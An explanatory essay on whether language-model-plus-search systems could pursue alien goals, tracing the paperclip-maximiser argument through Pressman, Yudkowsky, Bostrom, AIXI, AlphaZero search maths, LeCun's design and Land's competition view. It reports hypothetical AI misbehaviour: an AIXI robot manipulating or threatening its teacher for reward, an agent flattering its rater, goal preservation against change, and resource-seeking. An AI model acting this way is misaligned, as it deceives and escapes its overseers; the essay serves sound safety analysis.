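# AI systems that combine a language model with search: could they pursue alien goals, and how far does the danger depend on hardware?

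## What is the feared system, and what does the argument claim?

AI developers can combine a language model, which predicts what comes next in a text, with a search procedure, which tries out many possible actions and keeps the one with the best score. Such a system can plan as well as talk. If both parts were very strong and the score rewarded something of no value to people, the system might pursue it even if that harmed everyone. This is a new form of an old worry, usually illustrated by the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

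John David Pressman, who writes about AI and has built language-model agents, restated the worry in his 2025 essay "Varieties of Doom". In his version, the danger is that developers who keep adding hardware will end up with a machine that values intelligence only as a means. Such a machine could never have created itself, but engineers can build it. Pressman was responding to the philosopher Nick Land, who held that a self-improving mind would do better to value intelligence for its own sake.

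### Prediction, search and goals

A predictor is a model trained to estimate what comes next, and language models are the best-known kind. During training, the model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could follow. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. After training on enough text, a model given "The capital of France is" puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". It can produce essays, computer programs and plans by adding one token at a time. Because text also describes what people do and what happens to them as a result, a developer can use the same model to propose actions and predict their consequences.

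A language model may accurately predict where each of two chess moves leads without identifying which one to play. Search chooses by generating many possible actions or plans, scoring them and keeping the best. A tree search branches from each step into several possible next steps, and the number of steps it considers is its look-ahead. The computation required grows quickly with look-ahead. A chess position typically allows about thirty moves, so a program that examined every line four moves deep (two by each side) would have to score 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 positions. A fifth move brings the number above 24 million.

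The evaluator does the scoring. In a simple chess program it might be a formula that counts pieces, and in a stronger one it might be a neural network that estimates the chance of winning. Either way, the evaluator sets the goal of the search. If its scores were reversed, the program would play to lose, even with the same search and the same knowledge of the rules.

Chess also shows the difference between a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Checkmate is the program's terminal goal. Capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, and the program will sacrifice its own queen if that leads to mate. Intelligence can be either kind of goal, and some people value understanding for its own sake. A machine that valued intelligence only instrumentally would improve its own abilities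 only to the extent that doing so increased whatever its evaluator measures.

Compute is the amount of calculation done. Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to run it. A search that calls the model thousands of times to choose one action uses a lot of inference compute. Developers can get more out of a system through hardware scaling, which means more or faster chips and the data centres and power to run them, or through software progress, which means better algorithms, data and code that get more capability from the same chips.

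### Where the paperclip maximiser comes from

Older writers on machine intelligence, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, pictured humanity giving way to machines that were in some sense its children. Pressman credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with noticing that this picture assumes a mind able to replace us would have to be like ours. The standard counterexample became an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A LessWrong thread, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, traces the example to a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper with the same example that year, but papers take months to reach print, so the dates don't settle who thought of it first.

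Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of a paperclip-making machine to show that an artificial mind need not share human motives. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it could have a completely arbitrary sole goal and would resist any attempt to change it. In his scenario, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

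In the same paper, Bostrom treated an explicit top goal as a safety measure. He reasoned that an agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how well it serves X. Changing itself to want Y instead would make X less likely, so it will not rationally do so. A machine that starts out friendly would therefore stay friendly, and he took this as a good reason to build superintelligence with a definite, declared top goal. By the same reasoning, a machine whose top goal is making paperclips would keep that goal too.

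His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the factory version of the example famous. In a review on the website Fourmilab, a paperclip company installs a high-end computing system to handle design, manufacturing, purchasing and distribution, and the system becomes superintelligent. Retellings usually add a step in which the machine improves itself. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the site of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the machine improves its own algorithm because a smarter machine would get more clips.

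Yudkowsky says he meant something else. The LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer* distinguishes two failures. In an outer alignment failure, people give the machine the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, they aim at a sensible goal, but the machine develops a different one internally, which looks arbitrary from outside. According to the entry, Yudkowsky intended the inner kind, hence "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy the accidental goal most efficiently. In his longer account, part of which Pressman quotes, a company tries to train a research AI, perhaps only to follow orders safely. It patches the misbehaviour it can see, keeps scaling up the AI, and ends up with a machine whose goal grew out of something like a reward counter on a graphics chip. Pressman doesn't believe Yudkowsky had this in mind from the start. In any case,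 Bostrom's 2003 wording plainly describes programmers who get the goal wrong.

Yudkowsky's own formal definition, in *Paperclip maximizer*, covers both stories because it doesn't specify where the goal came from. It describes an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, the agent's score adds up the seconds that each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe, so ten clips that last a hundred seconds count the same as a hundred clips that last ten. The agent only has to prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, so it needn't be perfect or all-knowing.

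Pressman argues that people found it natural to picture a powerful mind with such a simple goal because the AI designs of the time looked like that. Before deep learning (the training of large neural networks), he writes, the closest thing to a toy general AI was MC-AIXI, a scaled-down version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. MC-AIXI combined tree search with a quantity to maximise, and it had no language. Anyone extrapolating from such a program would expect a superintelligent search whose goal a programmer had to write in code. Programmers could write code to count paperclips, but nobody knew how to write a function that measures human flourishing. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment by Yudkowsky, accordingly handles benevolence as a matter of design features and cognitive architecture for the builders to put in.

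Keith Henson disputed this picture early on, in an exchange with Yudkowsky (2004) on the SL4 mailing list. They discussed whether a machine could learn everything it needed to turn the world into paperclips without changing its goal. Henson doubted that the goal would stay fixed. A machine that thought about what paperclips are for might move on to plastic clips, then to report covers, and then stop fastening papers together and use magnetic media instead. In *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, one participant objects that nobody will actually build a paperclip maximiser, so people who rightly dismiss the example may also dismiss the risk.

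### Pressman's version

Pressman updates Yudkowsky's argument to cover language models. He treats intelligence as roughly two things, predicting the next token and searching for sequences of actions that reach a goal. His example of search is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Neither part includes kindness by default. Developers can train language models that are unkind, and programs play superhuman chess and Go with no notion of kindness. In humans, evolution produced kindness through kin selection and social life, and AI systems don't share that history.

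Pressman worries that even if developers train a kind predictor, search can override it. A tree search has little content of its own and relies on the predictor for knowledge, but it looks for whatever scores best, which may be an improbable course of action that the predictor would almost never propose unprompted. The deeper the search goes, the more its results fit accidental features of how the developers expressed the goal. This is over-optimisation, in which pushing a score too hard raises it while worsening what its designers wanted to measure. To avoid it, he thinks, developers would have to measure how much search pressure a given statement of the goal can withstand, stay below that limit, and improve the statement before searching further. He knew of no plausible, widely publicised plan for doing so.

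The argument about hardware comes a few paragraphs later and takes up only three sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps.

1. Developers can build a strong predictor and a strong search by piling up hardware, and can join them in one system. This is an empirical claim about engineering. Pressman wrote that nobody had yet got general AI out of the combination but that somebody eventually would.

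2. A crude goal can sit in the search. As a claim about what is possible, this one is conceptual: a search keeps whatever scores best, and nothing in the idea of a strong search rules out a silly score. It applies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of that thesis and credits Bostrom with formalising it. Whether a real system with a language model inside it would keep following a crude score is an empirical matter. Whether anyone would give it one is partly a matter of what developers choose.

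3. The goal need value further intelligence only instrumentally. This too is conceptual. LessWrong describes the paperclip maximiser in just these terms, as a machine that makes itself more intelligent because intelligence yields paperclips. Land's objection concerns how such a machine would fare against rivals, and that brings in facts about competition which the concept alone can't supply.

4. The system need not have been able to bring itself into existence. Pressman's reply to anyone who finds this a weakness is that "that's what the staff engineers at BigLab are for", BigLab being his stand-in for any large AI company. The step concerns human decisions. People choose to fund the machine, design it and switch it on, and their curiosity and skill do the work that a mind indifferent to intelligence might never have done for itself.

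5. The case is strongest where a design wins by using more hardware, and weaker where it wins by learning more efficiently from experience. That is an empirical claim about where capability comes from, and it rests on a decision as well, since somebody has to buy the hardware. Pressman doesn't spell out the reason. Presumably it is that efficient learning might favour a system with something like curiosity, whereas extra chips will strengthen a search whatever its evaluator counts.

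The hardware condition fits a view Pressman holds throughout the essay, that money and compute turned out to be the scarce ingredients in AI. Yudkowsky's circle once expected a few clever people to settle the future of AI with "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that would then rewrite itself into a superintelligence. Pressman's paperclip maximiser is instead an industrial product, and it doesn't have to improve itself to be dangerous. LessWrong also describes a possible paperclip scenario without runaway self-improvement, in which a borderline general AI with some fairly narrow trick takes over an already automated society.

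Pressman claims only that a paperclip maximiser could exist, calling it "theoretically and rigorously imaginable". He doubts that the first general AI systems will be like it, mainly because different models trained on data about the same world seem to learn similar representations of it, and these look more humanlike than talk of alien minds had led people to expect.

He puts the chance of a paperclip maximiser below 1%. He also tried to calculate it by guessing how likely AI successors are to have each of six traits, including consciousness, a capacity for boredom and continual learning. He then multiplied the chances that each trait is missing and got about 4 in 10 million, which he found a little extreme. This method treats the six traits as independent. It also counts only machines that lack all six, although a machine could be conscious, learn continually and still pursue only paperclips.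 The estimate of under 1% is therefore better read as his overall judgement than as the result of a calculation. Even so, he gives only about a one in three chance that AI successors would be recognisably valuable to us.

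## How do a predictor and a search work together, and where does the goal sit?

The cleanest description of a predictor joined to a search is AIXI, a one-line equation that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out in the early 2000s. No computer can run it, but it's the best place to start because prediction, look-ahead and the goal each have their own term, whereas in working systems they tend to be hard to tell apart.

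### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines two existing theories into a model called AIXI. Sequential decision theory picks the best action for an agent that already knows how likely each outcome is. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence generated by an unknown process. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to supply the probabilities that decision theory needs.

The agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, and its environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is just a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. For an agent whose life lasts *m* cycles, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of action at cycle *k* as

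$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum, over *q*, is the predictor. Each *q* is a computer program that might describe how the agent's world works, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. For each future the agent imagines, the sum counts only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce that future. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight and simpler explanations count for more. The agent learns by dropping programs as soon as its experience contradicts them.

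The goal is the term in square brackets, which adds up all the reward from now until the end of the agent's life. AIXI pursues nothing else. Everything to the left of the brackets is look-ahead, which amounts to a tree search through the agent's entire future. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. The two alternate until cycle *m*.

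Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter program is four times as probable, 80% against 20%. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise. Action B earns 3 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise. A's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI picks A. If B's possible reward were 5 instead of 3, its expected reward would be 1.0 and AIXI would pick B, even though the probabilities of the two programs had not changed.

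Claims that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent are based on its average performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns more expected reward across all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight, though another agent may do better in any given environment. AIXI is also a definition rather than a program, because it has to consider every possible program, and a real computer could only gradually approach its answer.

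The AIXI equation works the same way whether the reward comes from chess wins, a teacher's approval or a paperclip counter. Hutter raised the possibility that a robot with AIXI for a brain would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, and he left open whether pure reward maximisers would turn out to be friendly or psychopathic.

### A version that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) presented the first version of AIXI that a computer could run. This program is the MC-AIXI that Pressman had in mind, and it replaces each half of the equation with an approximation that is practical to compute.

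This approximation of AIXI uses context tree weighting instead of all possible programs. The technique comes from data compression and predicts a stream of ones and zeros one bit at a time. A single context tree takes the last few bits and looks up what has followed them before. Suppose a pattern has come up four times, followed three times by a 0 and once by a 1. The estimated chance that a 1 comes next is (1 + ½) / (4 + 1) = 0.3, where the added half keeps the estimate away from zero when there isn't much evidence. The method averages over every such tree up to a chosen depth and gives simpler trees more weight, just as AIXI gives shorter programs more weight. The number of trees is astronomical, but the average can be computed with an amount of work per bit that is proportional to the depth.

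MC-AIXI encodes its observations and rewards as bits and predicts both in the same way, given the actions it takes. This is distantly related to how a language model predicts tokens, but much weaker. To look ahead, MC-AIXI uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them.

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine small problems without giving it the rules. The problems included mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a slight bias, and Kuhn poker, a bluffing game with a three-card deck. On eight of the nine, MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play once it had enough experience and search. It needed a lot of experience for such simple games, with tic-tac-toe taking half a million cycles and Kuhn poker five million.

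The tree search made the most difference on a problem in which the agent starts on a chair, facing two doors with a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. Listening helps it locate the tiger only while it is sitting, and it must stand up to open a door. With tree search it averaged 3.97 points per cycle. Veness and colleagues then kept the same predictor but replaced the tree search with a cruder planner, which tried each first action and averaged over random continuations. The average fell to −0.97. On the other problems the cruder planner did about as well or only slightly worse. They attributed this to those problems being easy enough that an accurate model mattered more than a long plan.

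The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues describe as a subtlety it had yet to pick up. But they list rewards for eating food and clearing the maze, and none for catching a ghost. Chasing might have helped indirectly by removing a threat, but catching ghosts was never one of the agent's goals, as it is for a human player who knows the arcade game.

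They acknowledged that the predictor would need prohibitive amounts of experience for anything complicated, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. The search, however, would work with any predictor.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The search builds its tree gradually, through many short simulations. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Selection. Starting from the present situation, the program moves down the branches it already has, using a rule to choose among them, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
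2. Expansion. It adds a new branch there.
3. Simulation. It estimates how well things would go from the new branch. In the original method it plays on with random or rough-and-ready moves and sees how much reward it collects.
4. Backpropagation. It carries the result back up the path it took, updating the average value and the number of visits at every point along the way.

When time runs out, the program chooses an action using these averages or visit counts. The tree grows unevenly because the selection rule keeps sending simulations to promising branches. It also has to send some to branches the program has hardly tried, since a good action may have scored poorly by chance the first time.

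AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, brought a trained neural network into this procedure. The network looks at a position and gives each move a prior, meaning the probability that it is the one to play. It also estimates the value of the position, so AlphaZero doesn't need random play to the end. The program then follows whichever move has the highest score under the rule

$$\text{score} = Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

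*Q* is the average value found so far for the move, *P* is its prior, *n* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position. The second term, weighted by the constant *c*, is a bonus for moves that the network favours, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule to work by Rosin in 2011, which Silver and colleagues refined in 2017.

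Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, divided in proportion to the predictor's priors. The square root of 100 is 10.

| Action | Prior *P* | Visits *n* | Value *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.70 × 10 / 71 ≈ 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.25 × 10 / 26 ≈ 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 × 10 / 6 ≈ 0.08 | 0.78 |

The bonuses are nearly equal, so the values determine the choice, and the search visits C, the action with the lowest prior. If the values didn't change, C would keep the highest score for almost 600 visits in a row, until the bonus for B had grown enough for the search to return to B. AlphaZero chooses its move in proportion to visits, and by then C would have about 86% of them, even though the predictor rated it at only 5%. In practice the values do change, because each visit extends the search further along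 the branch, and C may turn out to be a mistake. But if the evaluator keeps scoring C highly, C's low prior soon stops affecting the choice much.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out how fast that happens. They showed that AlphaZero's search approximately maximises the expected value of its choice minus a penalty for departing from the predictor's priors. The weight on the penalty is $c\sqrt{N}/(|A|+N)$, where *N* is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of available actions. With three actions and *c* = 1, the weight falls from about 0.097 after 100 simulations to 0.010 after 10,000, so a hundred times more search cuts it to roughly a tenth. For programs of this kind, this gives a precise meaning to Pressman's claim that search can override a kind predictor, and the extent of the override depends on the amount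 of inference compute.

The predictor has a stronger influence on actions that the search has never tried. Suppose the moves the search has already tried score about 0.5, and an untried move starts with a value of 0 and a prior of 0.001. The untried move's bonus is 0.001 × √N, where N is the number of visits so far, so the search won't try it until it has made about 250,000 visits. If the prior is exactly zero, the search will never try the move.

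### Language models in each role

A language model can score actions as well as propose them and predict their results. In 2023, Christopher King suggested an agent in which the model would do all three. The agent would hold a conversation with a person who scores it at the end, and it would plan its messages to make that score as high as possible. The language model would be a plain predictor, with no further training. During the search, it would predict both the person's replies and the final score. King saw the agent as an approximation to AIXI, with the language model replacing Solomonoff induction and Monte Carlo tree search replacing AIXI's exhaustive look-ahead.

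A search over raw letters would spend nearly all its time on gibberish, so King proposed that the search choose the bits of a compressed message instead. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likely text than for unlikely text, so a phrase with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a phrase with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Random bits would then decompress into ordinary sentences, in the same proportions as the language model would write them, and the search would only have to find the ones that lead to a better score.

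King wanted an agent whose goal would be as easy to state as AIXI's. Developers usually make a language model useful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusting the model itself according to people's ratings, and it's hard to say afterwards what goal, if any, the model has picked up. The goal of King's agent is easy to state but not especially safe. The agent would plan across the whole conversation and favour whatever the model expects the person to reward, including flattery. King pointed out that it would be more short-sighted if each message were scored separately and it planned only for the next score.

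Researchers built working systems along similar lines in the same year. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), the search prompts the language model for several possible actions, such as sub-questions in a maths problem. The same model then predicts the situation that each action leads to, and the search adds these situations to the tree as new branches. After a fixed number of rounds, the search selects one complete line of reasoning.

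Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, applied tree search to reasoning steps written in ordinary language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the method into a thought generator, a state evaluator and a search algorithm, and illustrates it with the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the language model proposes three next steps. One might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model is then prompted to rate whether 24 is still reachable, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search prunes the hopeless branches, expands the promising ones and reaches (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports large gains over simpler prompting on this game and two other tasks.

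*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) extended the idea to agents that use tools and websites. The branches include real actions and the responses to them, so the system doesn't have to predict every result. The language model still scores the branches, and after a failed attempt it writes a short comment on what went wrong to guide the next attempt. This works only where the program can go back and try something else, which it can do by reloading a web page but not after sending an email.

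These systems are old by the field's standards, but their method is still in use. *SYMPHONY* (2026) describes Monte Carlo tree search with language-model agents, using an older selection rule that has no prior. The model therefore influences the search through the branches it proposes, and its probabilities don't affect the choice among existing branches.

### Search outside the model and inside it

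In all of these systems, an outside program runs the search and calls the language model as needed. Developers can also train a model to do the search itself by writing out the steps. *System-1.x* (Saha, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches and describes how a model learns to search in writing. A conventional algorithm solves thousands of mazes, and the researchers train the model on records of everything the algorithm tried, including dead ends. The trained model then writes a similar record before giving its answer. For a five-by-five maze with an eight-step solution, this takes about 1,500 tokens on average.

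Saha and colleagues trained one language model to plan either quickly, without search, or slowly, by writing out a search. The model also learned to divide each problem into easy parts for the quick method and hard parts for the slow one. The researchers could replace the written search with a conventional search program without changing the rest of the system. When they trained versions of the model on records from different search algorithms, each version explored mazes much as its algorithm did. For tasks this well defined, a search the model writes out and one run by a separate program are nearly interchangeable.

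The predictor and the search are harder to separate in the reasoning models that AI companies have released since late 2024. Developers reward these models during training for reaching right answers, and the models produce long stretches of working in which they try an approach, drop it and try another. Some of this looks like search, but nobody programmed the procedure. An engineer who runs an outside search can cap the number of simulations, inspect the rejected branches and replace the evaluator, but a reasoning model has no separate evaluator to replace. Whatever makes it drop one idea and pursue another is stored in the same billions of parameters as its knowledge. Its written working gives some evidence of how it makes these choices, but may not reflect everything the model computes.

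Pressman's argument treats search as a separate part that relies on the predictor, which fits only systems where an outside program does the searching. In a reasoning model, training has shaped search and prediction together, so a crude goal would have to come from the training rather than from a line of code. The two kinds of search can also be combined, with an outside program searching over the outputs of a model that already searches internally.

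### Where the goal sits

In an outside search, the goal sits in the evaluator, and developers have three main ways to build one. They can write a program, such as one that checks whether an expression equals 24 and uses each number once. They can train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an answer. Or they can prompt a language model to judge the candidates, as Tree of Thoughts does.

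A hand-written evaluator is the easiest kind to understand, but also the crudest, because it can measure only what a programmer can define. A reward model or a language-model judge can score something as vague as helpfulness, because it draws on what people have said and written about helpfulness. But the search will favour any plan that the network overrates, which leads to over-optimisation.

Pressman's second step, in which a crude goal sits in the search, therefore describes only one way of building these systems. When one language model proposes, predicts and judges, the goal comes from the same human text as the proposals. The search picks the options that the model rates highest, so the model's own judgement, rather than an alien evaluator, overrides its habits in proposing. Such a system might still go wrong, but it would do so differently from one whose search simply maximises the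 number of paperclips.

The predictor also affects which plan is chosen, even when the evaluator is a separate program. It generates the actions to be scored, so the search can't choose a plan that the predictor never proposes. It then predicts what each action would lead to. If it wrongly predicts that a plan will please people, even a sound evaluator will give the plan a high score. And because the predictor learned from text by people with their own aims, it may propose actions that serve those aims before any search begins.

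How far ahead the system looks is also part of its goal. Adding up reward over four steps can rank the same actions differently from adding it up over four thousand. MC-AIXI looked only four steps ahead in Pac-Man, so its evaluation of a detour left out any reward that came on the fifth step.

In AlphaZero and similar programs, the predictor also gradually takes on the evaluator's preferences. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes how the network is trained to match the choices that the search arrived at. In the worked example, the prior for action C would rise from 5% towards 86%, and the next search would start from that higher prior. After many rounds, the network will tend to act on the evaluator's preferences even without a search. Developers who trained a language model this way therefore couldn't count on removing an unwanted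 goal by switching off the search.

### LeCun's design

In a 2022 position paper, the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun proposed a design that keeps prediction, search and the goal separate. A world model predicts the results of a series of actions as an abstract summary rather than as text or pixels. A planner searches for the series of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A cost module calculates that cost, and a low cost is equivalent to a high score in other systems. Engineers write one part of the module, the intrinsic cost, and learning can't alter it. It is meant to work rather like hunger or pain in an animal. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost beyond the period the planner covers.

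LeCun claims that such a machine would be controllable. The planner produces only actions that minimise the cost, so engineers can control its behaviour by writing the cost function, including terms that act as guardrails. One such term could assign a very high cost to a household robot moving a knife quickly near a person. Language models, he says, have no cost module, and a clever prompt can get them to act against their training.

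LeCun's paper suggests that the intrinsic cost could include drives that make a machine well disposed towards people, but it doesn't say how to write them. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, objected in 2023 that this is the hardest part and that nobody knows how to do it. He argued that a capable planner with the wrong intrinsic cost would be dangerous because it would minimise that cost so well.

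LeCun seems right about the structure. A fixed cost module gives engineers a definite place to put a goal, and they can at least read what they put there. But this doesn't answer Byrnes's complaint, which is about the module's contents. A sensor can measure the speed of a knife, but "don't harm anyone" requires a concept of harm, which the machine would have to learn. Part of the goal would then sit in a trained network. There is a similar problem with the critic, a learned estimate that may fail in unfamiliar situations, because the planner depends on it for everything beyond its own look-ahead.

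The design is still under development in 2026. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company that builds world models. The best-known working example is V-JEPA 2, which came from his group at Meta earlier in 2025. This world model learned mostly from internet video. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements to pick up objects and put them down, in laboratories where it had never trained. Its cost function measured the difference between the predicted scene and a picture of the desired one, so its goal is easy to inspect. V-JEPA 2 doesn't test the intrinsic cost that LeCun and Byrnes disagree about, because a picture of a cup in the right place doesn't specify how to treat people.

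## Can a capable system value intelligence only as a means?

A search selects for whatever its evaluator scores, and none of the evaluators described so far rewarded intelligence. The orthogonality thesis extends this observation to minds in general. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals (his term for terminal goals) as two axes along which artificial minds could vary freely, with some caveats. One is that a simple mind can't hold a complicated goal.

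People use the thesis to defend three claims, and critics often attack one that its defenders aren't making.

1. Such a mind is possible. Among all the minds that could exist, at least one is brilliant and wants nothing but paperclips.
2. People could build one on purpose, and the crude goal would add little to the difficulty of building a brilliant mind.
3. One would arise by default from the way developers train AI systems, or would at least hold its own against other minds once it existed.

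To argue that a capable system could value intelligence only as a means, Yudkowsky imagines in *Orthogonality Thesis* an alien who credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special trouble. They would need the same knowledge of steel and factories whether they wanted the money or just the paperclips, so a mind that wanted only paperclips could plan just as well.

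Yudkowsky also states a strong form of the thesis, in which pursuing a goal is no harder for an intelligent agent than working out how to achieve it. Whether that holds for machines people can build depends on the design. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a system with a separate world model, planner and reward function, any of which engineers can easily replace. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn directly, without a planner, which actions score well under one reward function, and what they have learned may be useless under another. The strong form therefore fits a system whose search runs outside the language model much better than it fits a reasoning model.

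The third claim is the most disputed. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post that defends a version of Nick Land's view, accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that training, competition and self-modification would plausibly produce one. Pressman's argument requires only that such a mind is possible and that engineers could build it. The post could therefore be right about what happens by default without refuting him, unless competition or reflection would destroy a crude goal after engineers had built it in.

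### Clips now or capacity first

Suppose an agent has ten periods in which to make paperclips. Its capacity starts at one clip per period. In each period it can either make as many clips as its capacity allows, or make none and multiply its capacity by 1.6. Capacity stands for intelligence and anything else that helps the agent make clips. Investing in capacity helps more the earlier it happens, so the agent only has to decide how many periods to invest before it switches to making clips.

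| Periods of investment | Capacity afterwards | Periods of production | Clips made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 8 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 6 | 39.3 |
| 6 | 16.78 | 4 | 67.1 |
| 7 | 26.84 | 3 | 80.5 |
| 8 | 42.95 | 2 | 85.9 |
| 9 | 68.72 | 1 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 109.95 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to invest for eight periods and produce for two, which gives 85.9 clips, against 10 with no investment. A second agent that wants capacity for its own sake invests in all ten periods and ends with a capacity of almost 110 and no clips. The two agents act identically for the first eight periods, so an observer could not tell during that time which one cares about clips.

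Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something similar on a much larger scale. She thinks a friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser would both want to turn most of the earth into computing hardware, harvest the sun's energy faster and send probes across the galaxy. Their disagreement about the purpose of this work would probably matter only after millions of years.

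The clip-maker behaves this way only if it looks far enough ahead. If it looks two periods ahead, it expects 2 clips from producing in both and 1.6 from investing once and then producing, so it never invests and finishes with 10 clips. If it looks three periods ahead, it expects 3 clips from producing throughout and 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 from investing once and then producing, so it invests. If it plans afresh in every period, it keeps investing until only two periods remain, which is the best plan, even though it never looks more than three periods ahead.

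If each investment multiplies capacity by *g*, an agent that can see *n* periods ahead invests when *g*(*n* − 1) > *n*, or equivalently when *n* > *g*/(*g* − 1). For *g* = 1.6, the threshold is about 2.7 periods. If an investment raised capacity by only 10%, the threshold would be 11, and the clip-maker would never invest in a ten-period run. The agent that values capacity for its own sake would still invest every time, so the two would behave differently from the first period onward.

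If the run has no end and the agent always looks three periods ahead, it never makes a clip. In every period it plans to invest once and then produce twice, but after investing it plans again and reaches the same conclusion. An observer who saw only its behaviour would think it valued capacity for its own sake, although its evaluator counts only clips.

### Land's argument from competition

Land argued in a series of blog posts that a mind like the clip-maker wouldn't last. Survival, resources, efficiency and greater intelligence are usually called instrumental goals because they help achieve almost any other goal. Land thought they were the only real ends. In his view, nature has never produced a terminal value except by exaggerating an instrumental one, and an advanced mind can't treat its own thinking as a mere tool because its thinking is always work on itself. He concluded that such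 a mind would improve its own intelligence without limit and outcompete any mind that had to serve a goal imposed from outside.

Land illustrated the choice by changing an older thought experiment. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing and foresees that the pill would lead him to it. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land thought refusing this pill meant trusting something more than intelligence, and he expected those who refuse to lose to those who accept.

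Gandhi has less drastic options. He could look for a milder way of getting smarter, or first work out which of his values he most wants to keep. If a machine uses an external search, its builders or the machine itself can also enlarge the predictor without changing the evaluator, an option Gandhi lacks.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's view into a more definite argument about selection. Intelligence lets a creature adapt to new circumstances, so it helps in every way of life, whereas a claw helps in only one. Among agents that improve themselves and compete in complex environments, those whose goals naturally lead them to develop intelligence should therefore have an advantage. Even so, a mind devoted to intelligence might be indifferent to human survival.

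The post also argues that a crude goal creates extra work for the system that has it. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough physics, biology and strategy to beat everyone else, while keeping its idea of a paperclip intact as its picture of the world changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more useful. It also has to hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly, and to keep translating between physics and paperclips. The post suggests that this extra work could make it lose in a ruthless race.

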